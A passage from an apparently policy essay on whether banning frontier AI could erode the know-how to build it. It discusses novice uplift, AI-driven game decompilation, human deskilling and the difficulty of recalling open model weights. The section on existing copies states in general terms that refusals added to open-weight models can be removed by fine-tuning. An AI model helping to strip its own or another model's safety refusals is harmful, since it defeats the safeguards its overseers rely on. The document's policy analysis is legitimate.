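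Experts had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, since it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Yet 55% of the group without AI, who had only the internet, managed it. Personal contact may therefore be less necessary than scientists assume, at least for a skill that others have filmed.

AI training requires no manual skill, so it is more like computer-based biology tasks than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another trial, in which 57 novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such tasks as those without it. A future beginner who wanted to learn frontier training from an old model would probably do better than the novices in the laboratory.

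### Rebuilding the source code of games

Recovering video game code directly tests what AI can do with a finished artifact and no instructions. Programmers write a game in readable source code, which a compiler turns into machine code. Companies sell only the machine code, and some have lost or thrown away the source. In decompilation, people work backwards from the finished game to readable code. The strictest version, "matching" decompilation, requires the new code to compile to exactly the same machine code as the original.

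Volunteers used to spend years reverse engineering a single game. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) describes decompilation as historically slow and brutally difficult, but easy for AI now. In *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, McClure (2026) likewise reports that AI has made it much easier to take games apart and move them to new machines.

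Recovering a game's code from the finished game is reinvention from an artifact, and AI has made it fast. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument relies on such work being slow. But games are especially well suited to this, because a program can immediately show where each attempt differs from the original, so an AI model can make thousands of attempts without human judgement. Nobody can check a reconstructed training recipe this way, because training the model again takes months, and even the correct recipe might not produce exactly the same parameters on different machines. The recovered game code also lacks the original programmers' comments and their reasons for writing it that way.

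AI should therefore help most with the parts of a lost technology that people can test cheaply and automatically. These include much of the software for running a cluster, but not decisions about the largest training runs.

### If people stop practising

AI systems may preserve know-how while the people who use them lose it. If AI did most AI research and governments then withdrew the models, human researchers might not be able to do the work themselves. Skills would then take less than two generations to fade after a ban, because people would have lost much of them before it began.

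Under the learning curve with forgetting, if AI took over nine-tenths of the work and people learned nothing from supervising it, their effective experience would eventually fall to a tenth of its earlier level. It is doubtful that they would learn nothing, since the support agents did learn from their AI assistant.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automation can erode tacit knowledge across a whole economy. In the model, young workers do routine tasks alongside experts, and each later becomes as good as the best expert they met or as their own best idea allows, whichever is better. When firms automate the routine tasks, young workers meet fewer experts. With enough automation, tacit knowledge erodes and growth stops. AI assistants can partly make up for this by helping people who never learned the skill, but they also give beginners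 less reason to learn it. As a rough illustration rather than a forecast, Ide estimates that automating 5% of entry-level work would lower annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by 0.35 points.

Some evidence suggests that the first step is happening. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) cites payroll records from millions of American workers, which show that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 16% relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. Older people in the same occupations have kept their jobs. The essay argues that firms that don't hire beginners now will lack experts in 15 years. But the records measure hiring, not skill, and other causes may have contributed to the fall.

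The game decompilers have also lost part of their community. Their best-known site, decomp.dev, opened in 2024 to bring the projects together, and its progress bars encouraged volunteers to contribute, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its creator announced it would close because AI had "broken the community aspect". The creator also complained that people were abusing the projects. If fewer volunteers now learn to do this work by hand, the skill will depend increasingly on AI, though nobody has measured this.

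Two studies of what happens when the AI is suddenly unavailable had opposite results. The support agents kept some of their gains during software failures. But in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. These doctors found a growth in 28% of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not a controlled experiment, so differences between patients may explain some of the fall. Most of the agents were beginners learning a new job, while the doctors were already experts, like experienced AI researchers. This difference may explain why the agents improved and the doctors apparently got worse.

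Human skill might also recover once the AI was gone. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, summarises a model of "knowledge collapse" by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In their model, people who learn something for themselves also add to what everyone knows, for instance by posting the solution to a programming problem. Very accurate AI advice removes their reason to make the effort. If shared knowledge falls below a threshold, learning becomes less worthwhile and both decline together. To escape this, the three economists recommend a temporary moratorium on AI systems that give such advice, so that people start learning again, followed by a permanent limit on the systems' accuracy.

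In their model, a moratorium restores human knowledge, whereas supporters of uninvention would want it to let knowledge fade. The two aims concern different skills, so a government could in principle encourage people to relearn medicine while discouraging them from relearning AI training. But much of AI training consists of general programming, mathematics and data analysis, and people would get better at these if they had to do them without AI. Human ability might therefore be weakest just after AI systems are withdrawn and then improve.

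The idea that a ban could exploit human dependence on AI is mostly conjecture. Studies have found less hiring of beginners and, in one medical skill, worse performance without AI, but none has yet shown that AI researchers who rely on AI lose the ability to train models. It is also unclear how dependent they would be when a ban began. Most importantly, the idea would only work if governments managed to withdraw the models.

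### What a ban could do about existing copies

Governments could withdraw closed models fairly easily, at least if the companies cooperated. The weights are among the companies' best-guarded secrets, and relatively few people can access them. Inspectors could supervise their deletion, but could not rule out that an employee or foreign spy had taken a copy. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the country's records with the nuclear material it still had, but there is no comparable way to account for copies of a file.

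Open weights can remain available even after their developer tries to have them removed. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies stayed in circulation. Meta had not meant to make the model public, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba invite people to download and adapt theirs.

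China's government has so far not tried to take back what its companies have published. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The exemption may reflect commercial interests as much as doubts about enforcement, since open models have helped Chinese companies win users abroad. According to the same article, Chinese officials had also discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, which a government can control far more easily than models already released.

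A ban could still reduce how many people use the existing copies. Governments could order the large hosting sites to remove the files, forbid companies to offer the models and make possession illegal. Most businesses would obey, and a beginner would find it harder to get a good model. These measures would not stop the likeliest violators, such as a state or a determined group that had already saved a copy. Searching private computers for the files would require surveillance on a scale that many countries would reject, and an owner could encrypt the files or keep them on a disconnected drive.

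Controlling the chips is more practical. Inspectors could check which models run in large data centres and whether anyone is using them for forbidden research. The MIRI draft takes roughly this approach. It lets people keep running existing models, so capable AI teachers and research assistants would remain available throughout the ban. Data-centre operators could have these models refuse to help with frontier training, but anyone with a model's open weights can remove these refusals by fine-tuning it on their own machines.

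Even strict control of chips would miss smaller models. Developers have repeatedly made small models that match the large ones of a few years earlier, often by distillation. Many of these run on a single desktop computer. They are less capable research assistants than larger models, but they can explain published papers and write training code. To remove them, governments would have to collect or disable millions of ordinary computers.
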